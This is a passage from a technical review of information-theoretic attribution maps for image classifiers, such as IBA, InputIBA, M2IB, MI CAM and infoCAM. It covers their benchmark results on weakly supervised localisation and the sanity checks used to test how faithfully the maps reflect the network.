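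The quantity they want is the mutual information between $R$ and $Z$, but this depends on the distribution of $Z$ over all images, which nobody can calculate. They replace that distribution with a normal one, $Q(Z) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$, and use

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}_R\left[ D_{KL}\left( P(Z \mid R) \,\Vert\, Q(Z) \right) \right] = I(R;Z) + D_{KL}\left( P(Z) \,\Vert\, Q(Z) \right).$$

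The last term can't be negative, so $\mathcal{L}_I$ is an upper bound on the mutual information. For a single value that lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the divergence has a simple formula in nats:

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2} .$$

With equal parts of signal and noise ($\lambda = 0.5$), a value at the mean counts as 0.46 bits and a value three standard deviations from the mean counts as 2.08 bits. With less noise ($\lambda = 0.9$), a value one standard deviation from the mean counts as 3.19 bits.

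### What the bits in IBA count

The label doesn't appear in this formula and affects the map only by determining where the optimisation adds noise. The bits therefore measure how much information about the feature maps reaches the network's later layers, not how much information a region carries about the label.

One of Schulz and colleagues' examples shows the difference: in a photograph of monkeys, pixels in the faces have up to 3 bits each. Four pixels with 3 bits each total 12 bits, but an image can carry at most 10 bits about which of 1,000 equally common classes it belongs to.

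For whole images, the measured information far exceeds the information about the label. At Schulz and colleagues' preferred setting for ResNet-50, it averaged 0.098 per value in the feature maps. The layer they used has 512 feature maps with 28 by 28 locations each, or about 400,000 values, so the total is at least 39,000 bits. Most of this must be detail that is unrelated to the label but that the optimisation did not separate from the useful signal.

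The total also depends heavily on $\beta$. The next table gives $\beta$ multiplied by $k$, the number of values in the layer, with results for ResNet-50.

| $\beta$ times $k$ | Average information per value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 76.0% |
| 1 | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100 | 0.019 | 42.7% |

Schulz and colleagues value the bit as an absolute unit for comparing models, images and regions. But the amounts in the table differ by a factor of 13, so such comparisons make sense only at the same $\beta$, and the choice of layer also matters.

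The table also shows that adding optimised noise raised accuracy from 76.0% to nearly 100%. The optimisation uses the correct label, so it can suppress evidence against that label. An IBA map therefore shows what is enough to produce a given label and omits evidence against it, even if that evidence determined the network's original prediction.

A score of zero is more informative than a positive one, because $\mathcal{L}_I$ is an upper bound. If it is zero for an area, no information from that area gets through, and the network can reach its prediction without it. Class activation maps don't guarantee this. But the network may still use such an area when there is no noise, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. If a photograph contains several objects of the same kind, the bottleneck may discard some of them. With two copies, removing each in turn would give both a score near zero, while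 IBA may keep one and discard the other.

The guarantee also holds only for locations in a feature map, not for pixels. In VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues placed the bottleneck after the eighth convolutional layer, where each location covers 8 by 8 pixels but has a receptive field 60 pixels wide. This is much narrower than the 196 pixels of the last convolutional layer, but pixels in a blank part of the map can still influence the prediction through neighbouring locations.

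### How IBA performed

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on two networks that were standard at the time. In one test, they divided the image into tiles and replaced them one by one with a constant value, first from the highest score to the lowest and then in reverse. They measured the area between the two curves of the label's probability. Using both orders is a safeguard because networks are sensitive to small changes, and a map could do well in the first order alone by finding tiles whose replacement disrupts the network, even if those tiles contain nothing meaningful.

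The other test used 11,849 photographs in which a box around the object covered less than a third of the image. If the box contained $n$ pixels, the score was the share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. The table shows some of the results, and those from the first test are for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
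|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Replacing patches with zeros | 0.231 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA with a trained mask network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a modified form of backpropagation. The last row shows a variant in which a second network, trained on the whole dataset, predicts the noise, so the noise doesn't have to be optimised for each new image. This variant is faster but less accurate.

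In the tile test, IBA scored slightly higher than Guided Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and slightly lower on ResNet-50. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by maximising its score on this test, while the other methods kept the settings their inventors recommended. IBA's lead in the box test is much larger and harder to attribute to tuning.

Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, showed four physicians 30 lung scans with maps from a Covid-19 classifier. The physicians preferred IBA to Grad-CAM in most cases because Grad-CAM tended to highlight too much. IBA tended to highlight too little, which Demir and colleagues attributed to the penalty on information.

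The same tendency appeared in an earlier method, *InfoMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues, 2019), which trained a noisy bottleneck as part of a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. On average, 44% of the area it highlighted lay inside the boxes that marked the disease, compared with 12% for Grad-CAM on the same basic network. But InfoMask missed 80% of the area inside the boxes.

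### Bottlenecks for pixels and for captions

IBA maps are blurry because they come from an intermediate layer. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that moving the bottleneck closer to the image to sharpen the maps makes them worse. The normal distribution $Q(Z)$ is a reasonable approximation in deep layers but a poor one in early layers, where it greatly overestimates the information, so the optimisation removes too much. In the map for a photograph of a broom, the broom faded as they moved the bottleneck towards the first layer of VGG-16.

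InputIBA works backwards from a deep layer. It first fits an ordinary IBA bottleneck there, then trains a small generative model to find a noisy version of the image that produces the same distribution of features in that layer. Finally, it uses this noisy image in place of the crude normal approximation and fits a second mask directly to the pixels.

The change of reference also means that the information term penalizes only detail beyond what the deep layer has already selected. If the noisy image from the second step already shows a pixel perfectly, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives that pixel zero bits, however much of it the final mask lets through. InputIBA's map therefore shows the mask itself, with values from 0 to 1, rather than an amount of information.

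On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the boxes around objects, averaging over many thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. InputIBA also did best in a deletion test. In a test that retrained the classifier on images without the highlighted pixels, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM until they smoothed its maps. InputIBA took 24 seconds to produce one map.

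Other work has extended IBA to models that match images with text. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar if the caption fits the image. It has no fixed set of labels, so IBA's cross-entropy term cannot be used. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) replaces that term with the similarity between the noisy image's embedding and the caption's embedding. A second bottleneck does the same for the caption. The method, M2IB, keeps what the image and the caption have in common and discards as much of the rest as possible.

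M2IB needs 100 runs and 1.2 seconds for each image-caption pair. Wang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 pairs from the web by dimming each image according to its map. This made the image match its caption better in 41.6% of cases, compared with 37.4% for the next best method and 17.8% for Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues also report that the maps are sensitive to the settings and sometimes cover only part of an object, such as a bridge or the sea.

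The meaning of a zero score is less clear in M2IB than in IBA. M2IB compares the noisy features with a standard normal distribution and treats the variance of the noise as a setting to tune. Unless that variance is 1, even pure noise differs from the standard normal and gets a positive score. *TIB* (2026), a successor to M2IB, predicts a separate variance for each image or caption and otherwise follows M2IB's set-up, with half as many runs.

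### Mutual information with the image

A method can use mutual information without measuring anything about the label. Iyer, Iyer and Ammal (2025), in *MI CAM*, build a class activation map whose weights don't come from the classifier's final layers. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, convert the image to greyscale, and calculate the mutual information between the two sets of values, treating the pixels of this one image as the samples. The map is

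$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_k I(g_k;x)\, g_k(a,b)\right).$$

A feature gets a high weight if its value at a location is easy to predict from the brightness there, or if the brightness is easy to predict from the feature's value. Suppose the top half of a photograph is white sky, the bottom half is dark sea, and a white gull covers an eighth of the picture, all within the top half. A feature that is active wherever the picture is white has 1 bit of mutual information with the brightness, and a feature that is active only on the gull has 0.14 bits. The first feature gets about seven times the weight of the second, although only the second identifies the bird.

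The calculation doesn't use a label, so the map is the same for every label. Iyer and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes bias towards a class, but it also means the map can't show why a network chose one label over another. For example, VGG-16 has three fully connected layers between its last feature maps and its logits. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would ruin the predictions but leave the map unchanged.

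MI CAM still did well in Iyer and colleagues' tests on VGG-16. Its deletion score was 0.334, better than Grad-CAM's 0.364. When they kept only the pixels above a threshold and blacked out the rest, the label's score fell by an average of 79% with MI CAM and 90% with Grad-CAM. MI CAM can get such results without using the label because most ImageNet photographs show one prominent object, so a map of whatever stands out will often find the object that the label names. A harder test would use photographs that each show two different objects and require a map of each object.

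Iyer and colleagues also describe the maps as causal, because the weights change when they alter pixels in the image. But a quantity calculated from an image will usually change when the pixels do. To show that a feature affects the prediction, they would have to alter the feature and check whether the prediction changes.

### Comparing the methods

The next table compares these methods with the infoCAM of Qin and colleagues. The running times come from different networks and graphics cards, so only large differences are meaningful.

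| Method | What the map shows | Unit | Specific to a label? | Cost per image | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoCAM | Contribution to the label's logit minus the average contribution to the others | Nats | Yes | One run | Last feature maps and final weights |
| Prediction difference analysis | Weight of evidence for the label over its negation, given the rest of the image | Bits | Yes | 20 to 70 minutes | Predicted probabilities |
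| PMI map | PMI with the label, given the rest of the image | Bits | Yes | Under 30 minutes | Predicted probabilities and a patch generator |
| Information gain map | Change in the probabilities of all labels, given the rest of the image | Bits | No | Comes with the PMI map | Same as the PMI map |
| Pixel information from a diffusion model | How much a word helps the model predict noise at the pixel | Nats or bits | Specific to a word | Runs at many noise levels | A text-to-image model, but no classifier |
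| IBA | Upper bound on the information that passes through a layer | Bits | Yes | About 100 runs | An intermediate layer and gradients |
| InputIBA | How much of each pixel the mask lets through | None (0 to 1) | Yes | 24 seconds | An intermediate layer and gradients |
| M2IB | Approximate information that passes through a layer | Nats or bits | Specific to a caption | 100 runs, or 1.2 seconds | Intermediate layers and gradients |
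| MI CAM | Feature maps weighted by their mutual information with the image's brightness | None | No | One run and one estimate per feature map | Last feature maps |

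## How well the maps locate objects

InfoCAM needs only one run of the network per image, so it is practical to use on whole datasets. Qin and colleagues tested it on weakly supervised localisation, where a model trained only on image labels has to draw a box around the labelled object. The predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a box drawn by a person is above 50%. This ratio is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

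Maps that spread over the whole object score better on localisation tests. A well-placed box around a bird's head fails if it covers only 30% of the true box, while a box that contains the whole bird passes even with 1.9 times the area of the true box, because the ratio is 0.53.

Researchers commonly use two scores. The known-class score uses the map for the correct label, whatever the network predicted. The top-1 score uses the map for the network's top-ranked label, and that label must also be correct.

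### Tests on birds, small photographs and digits

The bird photographs came from CUB-200-2011, which has 5,994 training images and 5,794 other images. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images. Qin and colleagues used half of the images outside each training set to choose the round of training with the best classification accuracy. They reported results on the other half, about 2,900 bird photographs and 5,000 Tiny-ImageNet images.

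The experiments used ResNet-50 and a version of VGG-16 with average pooling. On the bird images, InfoCAM's sliding window was 5 cells wide for VGG-16 and 4 for ResNet-50. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 3 cells wide for both networks.

They also trained each network with attention-based dropout, a 2019 method that encourages a classifier to use more of the object. It scores the locations in an internal layer by how active they are. At some training steps, it blanks out the highest-scoring locations, so the network has to classify the image from the rest. At the other steps, it uses the scores to strengthen the active locations, which helps classification. One setting controls how often it blanks out locations, and another controls how large an area it removes.

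The table gives the known-class scores and each network's classification accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Dropout | CAM | InfoCAM | InfoCAM+ | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, VGG-16 | No | 42.49 | 52.96 | 59.43 | 73.97 |
| Birds, VGG-16 | Yes | 71.59 | 73.35 | 75.89 | 71.05 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | No | 61.66 | 64.78 | 68.99 | 80.54 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Yes | 57.83 | 67.75 | 69.63 | 79.22 |
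| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | No | 53.49 | 55.50 | 55.25 | 55.25 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | Yes | 52.75 | 53.95 | 53.91 | 52.48 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 54.56 | 57.79 | 57.71 | 66.45 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | 52.66 | 54.18 | 53.70 | 63.21 |

InfoCAM beat CAM in all eight rows, by 1.2 to 10.5 percentage points. InfoCAM+ beat infoCAM by 1.9 to 6.5 points on the bird images, so Qin and colleagues' statement that the two perform comparably is true only on Tiny-ImageNet.

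The top-1 scores also rose in every row. For ResNet-50 without dropout on the birds, they were 50.84% for CAM, 53.22% for infoCAM and 55.83% for infoCAM+. All three maps come from the same trained network and use the same predictions, so the whole gain comes from better boxes.

Dropout raised CAM's score by 29 points for VGG-16 on the birds, a larger effect than infoCAM's, but lowered it by 4 points for ResNet-50. On Tiny-ImageNet it lowered every score, perhaps because, as Qin and colleagues suggest, every part of a small image is needed. Dropout also lowered each network's classification accuracy by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

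A final test used images with up to two handwritten digits from MNIST, one on each side. Each side had a 70% chance of containing a digit, and images with no digits were discarded. Localisation accuracy was 91% with CAM and 98% with infoCAM. Qin and colleagues describe the classifier as a set of separate yes-or-no decisions, one per digit. InfoCAM's subtraction has no effect on such a classifier, so the 7-point gain probably came from something else, such as the sliding window.

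### Smoothing and subtraction

The derivation from mutual information justifies subtracting the other labels' contributions, but not using the sliding window, which smooths the map. Qin and colleagues tested the two parts separately and got the following known-class scores. The last column repeats infoCAM's scores from the main results.

| Test | Neither (CAM) | Subtraction only | Window only | Both (infoCAM) |
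|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, VGG-16 | 42.49 | 47.59 | 53.40 | 52.96 |
| Birds, VGG-16, dropout | 71.59 | 75.78 | 73.56 | 73.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 54.56 | 54.29 | 57.73 | 57.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50, dropout | 52.66 | 52.52 | 54.15 | 54.18 |

The caption in the original paper labels the last two rows as results on birds. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the plain CAM scores in those rows, 54.56 and 52.66, are identical to those for ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet in the main results. They should therefore be compared with the infoCAM scores for Tiny-ImageNet. The slight fall from subtraction alone then also comes from Tiny-ImageNet, and there is no such test of ResNet-50 on birds.

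The results don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that both parts are necessary (or "indispensable", in the longer version of the paper). Once the window is in place, adding the subtraction changes the score by −0.44, −0.21, +0.06 and +0.03 points. The largest difference amounts to about 13 photographs. In three of the four rows, the window alone gives essentially all of the improvement over CAM.

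The exception is VGG-16 with dropout on the birds. Subtraction alone raised the score by 4.2 points there and the window alone by 2.0, but using both was worse than subtraction alone. Subtraction can evidently improve the boxes in some networks, but combining it with the window gave no real benefit in any row.

The evidence for subtraction is stronger with InfoCAM+. On the bird images with VGG-16, it beat the window alone by 6.0 points without dropout and 2.3 points with dropout. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-50, it did no better than the window alone. The gain on the bird images comes from comparing the label with the least supported label, not with the average over all the others.

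Yang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, independently tested almost the same subtraction a month before the first infoCAM preprint. They subtracted the map of the least probable label from the map of the most probable one. They justified this without information theory, by observing that the map of a very unlikely label tends to be high on the background and low on the object, so subtracting it suppresses the background.

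Their network was a VGG with extra modules that relate distant parts of the image. The table gives their top-1 localisation accuracy, in per cent.

| Map | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked label | 45.8 | 49.5 |
| Lowest-ranked label, inverted | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Highest minus lowest | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Highest minus the ten lowest | 50.2 | 51.9 |

Subtraction helped on both datasets, but the second row suggests an explanation other than evidence for the label. The inverted map of the least likely label locates objects about as well as the predicted label's map, and slightly better on ImageNet, although it doesn't use the predicted label's weights. It shows where there is an object of some kind, and adding it to a CAM helps fill in the object's outline. InfoCAM+ may improve boxes for the same reason.

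### How much depends on the threshold

Smoothing and subtraction both change which cells pass the 20% threshold. Suppose a row of six cells at the edge of the grid contains a bird's head with a value of 10, three body cells with 1.5 each, and two grass cells with 0. The threshold is 20% of the highest value, or 2, so only the head passes. If we replace each value with the sum of the cell and its neighbours, the row becomes 11.5, 13, 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 0. The threshold rises to 2.6, and the head and the whole body pass. But lowering the threshold to 10% on the original row would select the same four cells.

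Subtraction can have a similar effect. If the average map of the other labels is −1 everywhere, subtracting it adds 1 to each cell, and the row becomes 11, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1. The threshold rises only to 2.2, so the body passes again. A fraction of the maximum means little when the map has no fixed zero, so this could be seen as an advantage of infoCAM. But if the offset is the same at every cell, it is simpler to subtract the map's lowest value before applying the threshold.

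Choe and colleagues showed that much of the field's apparent progress came from choices of this kind. Between 2016 and 2019, published top-1 scores on the birds rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for attention-based dropout. But different papers used different thresholds, and several chose their settings by looking at results on the test images. That requires the hand-drawn boxes, which a weakly supervised method is supposed to do without.

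They therefore compared CAM and five later methods under equal conditions. For every network and dataset, they tried 30 random settings of each method and chose among them using the same small set of images with boxes, which included about five new photographs of each bird species. They then scored each method's maps at the threshold that worked best for that method, so that no method gained an advantage just because a fixed threshold suited it.

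Averaged over three datasets and three networks, CAM scored 63.8%, and the later methods ranged from 1.1 points worse to 0.2 points better. Attention-based dropout gained 2.0 points on the bird dataset but lost 1.4 on ImageNet and 0.9 on OpenImages. It was also very sensitive to its settings. On the bird dataset, two thirds of all the trials did worse than a baseline that uses no learning and places a blob in the centre of every picture.

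The first version of the paper called the recent improvements illusory. The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), says more cautiously that they may be overestimated.

### What this means for infoCAM

The centre baseline, which ignores the image, scored 59.7% on the bird photographs. With VGG-16 and no dropout, infoCAM+ did only about as well, at 59.43%, while CAM scored 42.49%. The comparison is approximate because Qin and colleagues used half of the test photographs and a fixed threshold, while the baseline used the best possible threshold.

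Plain CAM did much better in Choe and colleagues' tests, scoring 71.1% with VGG-16 and 73.2% with ResNet-50, both higher than infoCAM+ without dropout. With a VGG-16 trained with dropout, plain CAM scored 75.6%, almost the same as Qin and colleagues' 75.89% for infoCAM+. A well-chosen threshold and training settings can therefore improve scores as much as the new map does.

The threshold does not account for the whole difference. Choe and colleagues also used boxes to decide when to stop training, and localization was often best before the network had learned to classify. Their VGG-16 with a known-class score of 71.1% classified the species correctly in only 26.8% of photographs. Qin and colleagues' networks were much better classifiers, and the corresponding VGG-16 was correct for 74%. Choe and colleagues later recommended evaluating networks at the end of training.

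Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much the choice of network matters. They trained ResNet-50 on the birds with many settings. Plain CAM's known-class score was 29.4% when they chose the settings and stopping point by classification accuracy, and 70.4% when they chose them with hand-drawn boxes. They used the test boxes to find the best threshold in both cases, so the 41-point gap comes from the network alone.

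By this standard, Qin and colleagues were right to choose the training round by classification accuracy, which doesn't require boxes. But they took their other training settings from the paper that introduced attention-based dropout, and Choe and colleagues list that paper among those that chose settings on the test images. Information from boxes may therefore have indirectly influenced these settings. This affects CAM and infoCAM equally, because both used the same networks.

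The window size affects only infoCAM. Qin and colleagues don't explain why it was 5 in one case, 4 in another and 3 in the rest. If they chose the sizes by comparing boxes, they tuned infoCAM for each test but didn't tune CAM, whose threshold stayed at the 20% that Zhou and colleagues had proposed for other networks. If they made that choice on the test images, the reported gains are also too large.

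A fair comparison would give CAM an adjustable threshold and infoCAM an adjustable window, and choose both on images separate from the test images. It would also include a smoothed CAM, which the ablation suggests would do as well as infoCAM. Murtaza and colleagues offer a way to choose such settings without hand-drawn boxes. They have an existing model such as CLIP propose approximate boxes, then use these to choose both the network and the threshold. Plain CAM scored 68.0% on the birds this way, close to the 69.2% it reached when they used hand-drawn boxes instead.

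Murtaza and colleagues also retested the method of Yang and colleagues. When tuned by classification accuracy, it scored 52.7% on the birds, against 29.4% for CAM. When tuned with bounding boxes, it scored 65.6%, below CAM's 70.4%. Subtraction may therefore be most useful when there are no bounding boxes to tune with, although the two methods ran on different networks, which may explain the difference.

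Even a few boxes are more useful for training than for tuning. Choe and colleagues trained a simple model to find birds on the roughly five boxes per species that the other methods had used to choose settings. It averaged 92.0% over three networks, compared with 70.8% for the best weakly supervised methods. One box per species was enough to beat CAM, because the species look similar and the model could learn from all 200 boxes together.

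### Localisation in 2025 and 2026

The infoCAM results are now mainly of historical interest, because the best recent systems don't read an object's position from the final weights of a convolutional classifier. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and adds two small parts without changing the original model. One part predicts the label for the whole image. The other assigns each patch to the foreground, the background or an ambiguous category for things that are neither. This second part is trained to make the foreground patches sufficient to identify the label and the background patches insufficient.

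They compare their system with several earlier ones, including TS-CAM, which combines a transformer's attention with maps for each class, and GenPromp, which uses an image generator with about a billion parameters. The known-class scores, in per cent, show how much the field has progressed.

| Method | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CAM with VGG-16 | 55.1 | 59.0 |
| TS-CAM (2021) | 87.7 | 67.6 |
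| GenPromp (2023) | 98.0 | 75.0 |
| TriLite (2026) | 98.5 | 77.9 |

On the birds, scores at 50% overlap have almost no room left to improve, but the boxes can still be inexact. Murtaza and colleagues found that a 2023 transformer method with a known-class score of 92.1% had an average intersection over union of only 73.7%, and they recommend reporting this average directly. Choe and colleagues had proposed averaging the accuracy at overlaps of 30%, 50% and 70%. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) still uses their measure and code to test VGG-16 and a transformer on the birds.

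*Region-CAM* (2025) compares several versions of class activation maps by top-1 localisation on ImageNet and notes that the results depend on the threshold. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) trains classifiers with boxes so that their maps fit objects better. On the birds, boxes for a tenth of the training images raised the score averaged over the three overlaps from 58.8% to 63.1%, and boxes for all of them raised it to 66.3%. The paper lists specialised localisation systems only for reference, because their maps locate the object and don't explain a classifier's prediction.

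### Finding the object and explaining the prediction

Sabaghi and Oramas remark that a CAM often covers only part of the object because it highlights what matters for classification. This is a defect for localisation, but it may be right for explanation. If a network recognises an albatross by its head alone, a map that covers only the head describes the network correctly, but the resulting box fails the localisation test. A map of the whole bird passes the test but wrongly suggests that the network also uses the wings.

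Qin and colleagues tested two ways of widening a map. Attention-based dropout changes the network, so a wider map may reflect a classifier that uses more of the bird. The sliding window spreads the high score at the bird's head over neighbouring cells of the map but leaves the network and its predictions unchanged. The window's gain of 11 points for VGG-16 on the birds is therefore no evidence that the smoothed map explains the network better.

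A map can also match the object when the network relies on something else. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the example of a set of brain scans in which parts outside the tumour can reveal its type. A classifier trained on them may use evidence from both inside and outside the tumour. Concentrating its heat map on the tumour would improve the localisation score but wouldn't show that changing those pixels affects the prediction more than changing the rest of the scan.

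## What the maps show about the features a network relies on

A heat map that peaks on an albatross's head shows that the network recognises albatrosses by their heads only if three conditions hold, none of which a localisation score tests. The region's score must be faithful, meaning it reflects how the network arrived at its output. It must come from the head itself rather than, say, the contrast between the head and the sea. The pattern must also hold for other photographs of albatrosses.

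### What researchers have read from the maps

In the bird photographs of Qin and colleagues, CAM highlights the head, whereas infoCAM also covers the body. Both maps come from the same network, and infoCAM's sliding window probably accounts for part of the difference. The subtraction may account for another part, since a body that adds little to the label's logit may still lower the logits of other bird labels. Testing whether the network needs the body would require covering or changing it and checking whether the prediction changes, an experiment that Qin and colleagues do not report.

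Yi and colleagues drew more specific conclusions about VGG19 from their PMI maps, which show how much evidence for a label each patch adds to the rest of the image. In photographs of swings, the person on the swing supported the label "swing" more than the swing did. Most of the training photographs for this class show someone riding the swing, so they concluded that the network had learned to treat a person as evidence for the label. In photographs that VGG19 labelled "Band Aid" or "police van", the maps highlighted the printed words "BAND-AID" and "POLICE", which also appear in the training photographs for those classes.

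In another example, VGG19 mistook an ox for a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The map for "ox" showed the animal's face as evidence for that label and its horns as evidence against it, while the map for "hartebeest" showed the horns as evidence for that label. Yi and colleagues explain that all the hartebeests in the training photographs have horns, but not all the oxen do. If half of the ox photographs showed horns, seeing horns would provide 1 bit of evidence for a hartebeest over an ox.

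The training photographs make these readings plausible, but the swing example may have another explanation. PMI maps give low scores to patches that are easy to predict from their surroundings. A generator can easily restore a missing piece of chain from the chain above and below it, but it can't easily restore a face. The swing could therefore score lower than the rider even if the network relied on both equally. Comparing the network's predictions for empty and occupied swings would test this more directly.

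### Changing the image

Yi and colleagues tested whether the network relies on printed words by erasing the letters of "BAND-AID" one at a time. The probability of the label dropped considerably after the first couple of letters. This is better evidence than the map because it shows that changing the word changes the prediction. It doesn't show that VGG19 can read, and they think the network more likely learned a visual pattern common to the printed words. Replacing the word with other red letters would help distinguish the two explanations. Erasing equally large areas elsewhere would also be a useful control, since classifiers often lose confidence in an altered photograph wherever the change is.

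That concern doesn't apply to the earlier test, in which removing the supposed negative evidence made the network more confident, because damage to the photograph alone is unlikely to explain a rise in confidence. The result supports the negative scores on average, but not any particular interpretation of them, such as the one about the horns.

Yi and colleagues also compared four networks that gave the same labels to three photographs. The networks' PMI maps highlighted similar areas in one photograph and different areas in the other two. VGG19 may therefore rely on features that another network does not, even when both assign the same label.

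### Checking that a map depends on the network

A faithful map should change if the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and redraws the map at each step. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing general about the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct ones.

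Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Guided Grad-CAM had done about as well as information bottleneck attribution (IBA) in the tile test described earlier, so a method can score well on a removal test and still fail these checks.

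The results also depend on how one compares the maps. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values. After several of the network's layers were randomised, its map still showed the outline of a bird, although the correlation between the original and new scores, taking their signs into account, had fallen to about zero. The choice of comparison also matters for Grad-CAM, because by one common measure of visual similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

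Yi and colleagues ran both tests on VGG19 and report that PMI maps and information gain maps passed. When every layer was random, the information gain map was almost blank, because no patch made much difference to the predictions. They illustrate this with example photographs. The result is unsurprising, since both maps depend only on the network's predictions, which randomising the weights destroys.

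Qin and colleagues report no such test for infoCAM, but we can estimate what would happen if the final layer had random weights with a mean of zero. InfoCAM would then be almost the same as CAM, as explained earlier. Its scores would be negative about as often as positive, and the map would look clearly different.

InfoCAM+ would probably change less. With 200 labels, each cell's contributions to the logits would behave like 200 random draws, and their spread would grow with the overall activity of the feature maps at that cell. The lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. Subtracting the lowest contribution would give nearly every cell a positive score and the most active cells the highest scores. Those cells usually lie on the object, so infoCAM+ could produce a plausible map from a network that can't classify anything.

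MI CAM ignores the last three layers of VGG-16, so it would also fail the early steps of the first test. Even passing both tests is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a pattern of dots generated from the network's weights would pass, since it would change whenever the weights did.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether a map stays the same when nothing relevant changes. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of the handwritten digits in MNIST and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to compensate, so every later value in the network, including the predictions, stayed the same. Gradient maps didn't change, but multiplying the gradients by the pixel values gave different maps for the original and adjusted networks. When they added a chequered pattern instead of subtracting 1, the pattern appeared in several of the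 maps.

CAM and infoCAM would pass this test because they start from the last feature maps, which don't change. But a similar change to those feature maps does affect them. In the earlier example with an ear, fur, grass and a collar, suppose we add a feature that has the same value at the grass cell in every image and contributes 4 to the "cat" logit. Lowering the bias for "cat" by 4 cancels this out, so no prediction changes, but the infoCAM score of the grass rises from 0 to 4, higher than the ear's 3. Subtracting each cell's average score over many images would fix this. PMI maps don't have the problem because they depend only on predictions.

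### Evidence that people can't see

A faithful score can still mislead people about which feature produced it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an image sufficient for a confident prediction. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they kept the last 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, and replaced the rest with a constant. The remaining pixels look like scattered dots.

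The table shows the results for ResNet18, an 18-layer network. The four people whose results are in the last row saw selections from three networks, and only for photographs that the networks had classified confidently and correctly.

| Classifier | What it classified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on whole images | Whole images | 95.2% |
| Same network | The selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
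| Same network | A random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Another network trained the same way | The selected 5% of pixels | 25.8% |
| New network trained on selected pixels | The selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| New network trained on random pixels | A random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |
| People | The selected 5% of pixels | 19.2% |

An accuracy of 94.8% on ten equally common classes implies that the selected pixels give the network at least 2.9 of the possible 3.3 bits about the label. People shown the same pixels did only somewhat better than the 10% expected from guessing. A map that highlighted these pixels could therefore be faithful without showing any feature a person would recognise.

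Carter and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet. The pixels that an Inception v3 network needed for 90% confidence made up 9% of the image on average and were often near its borders. In an image of a pizza, these pixels traced the plate and the table rather than the pizza. In an image of a giant panda, they included bamboo.

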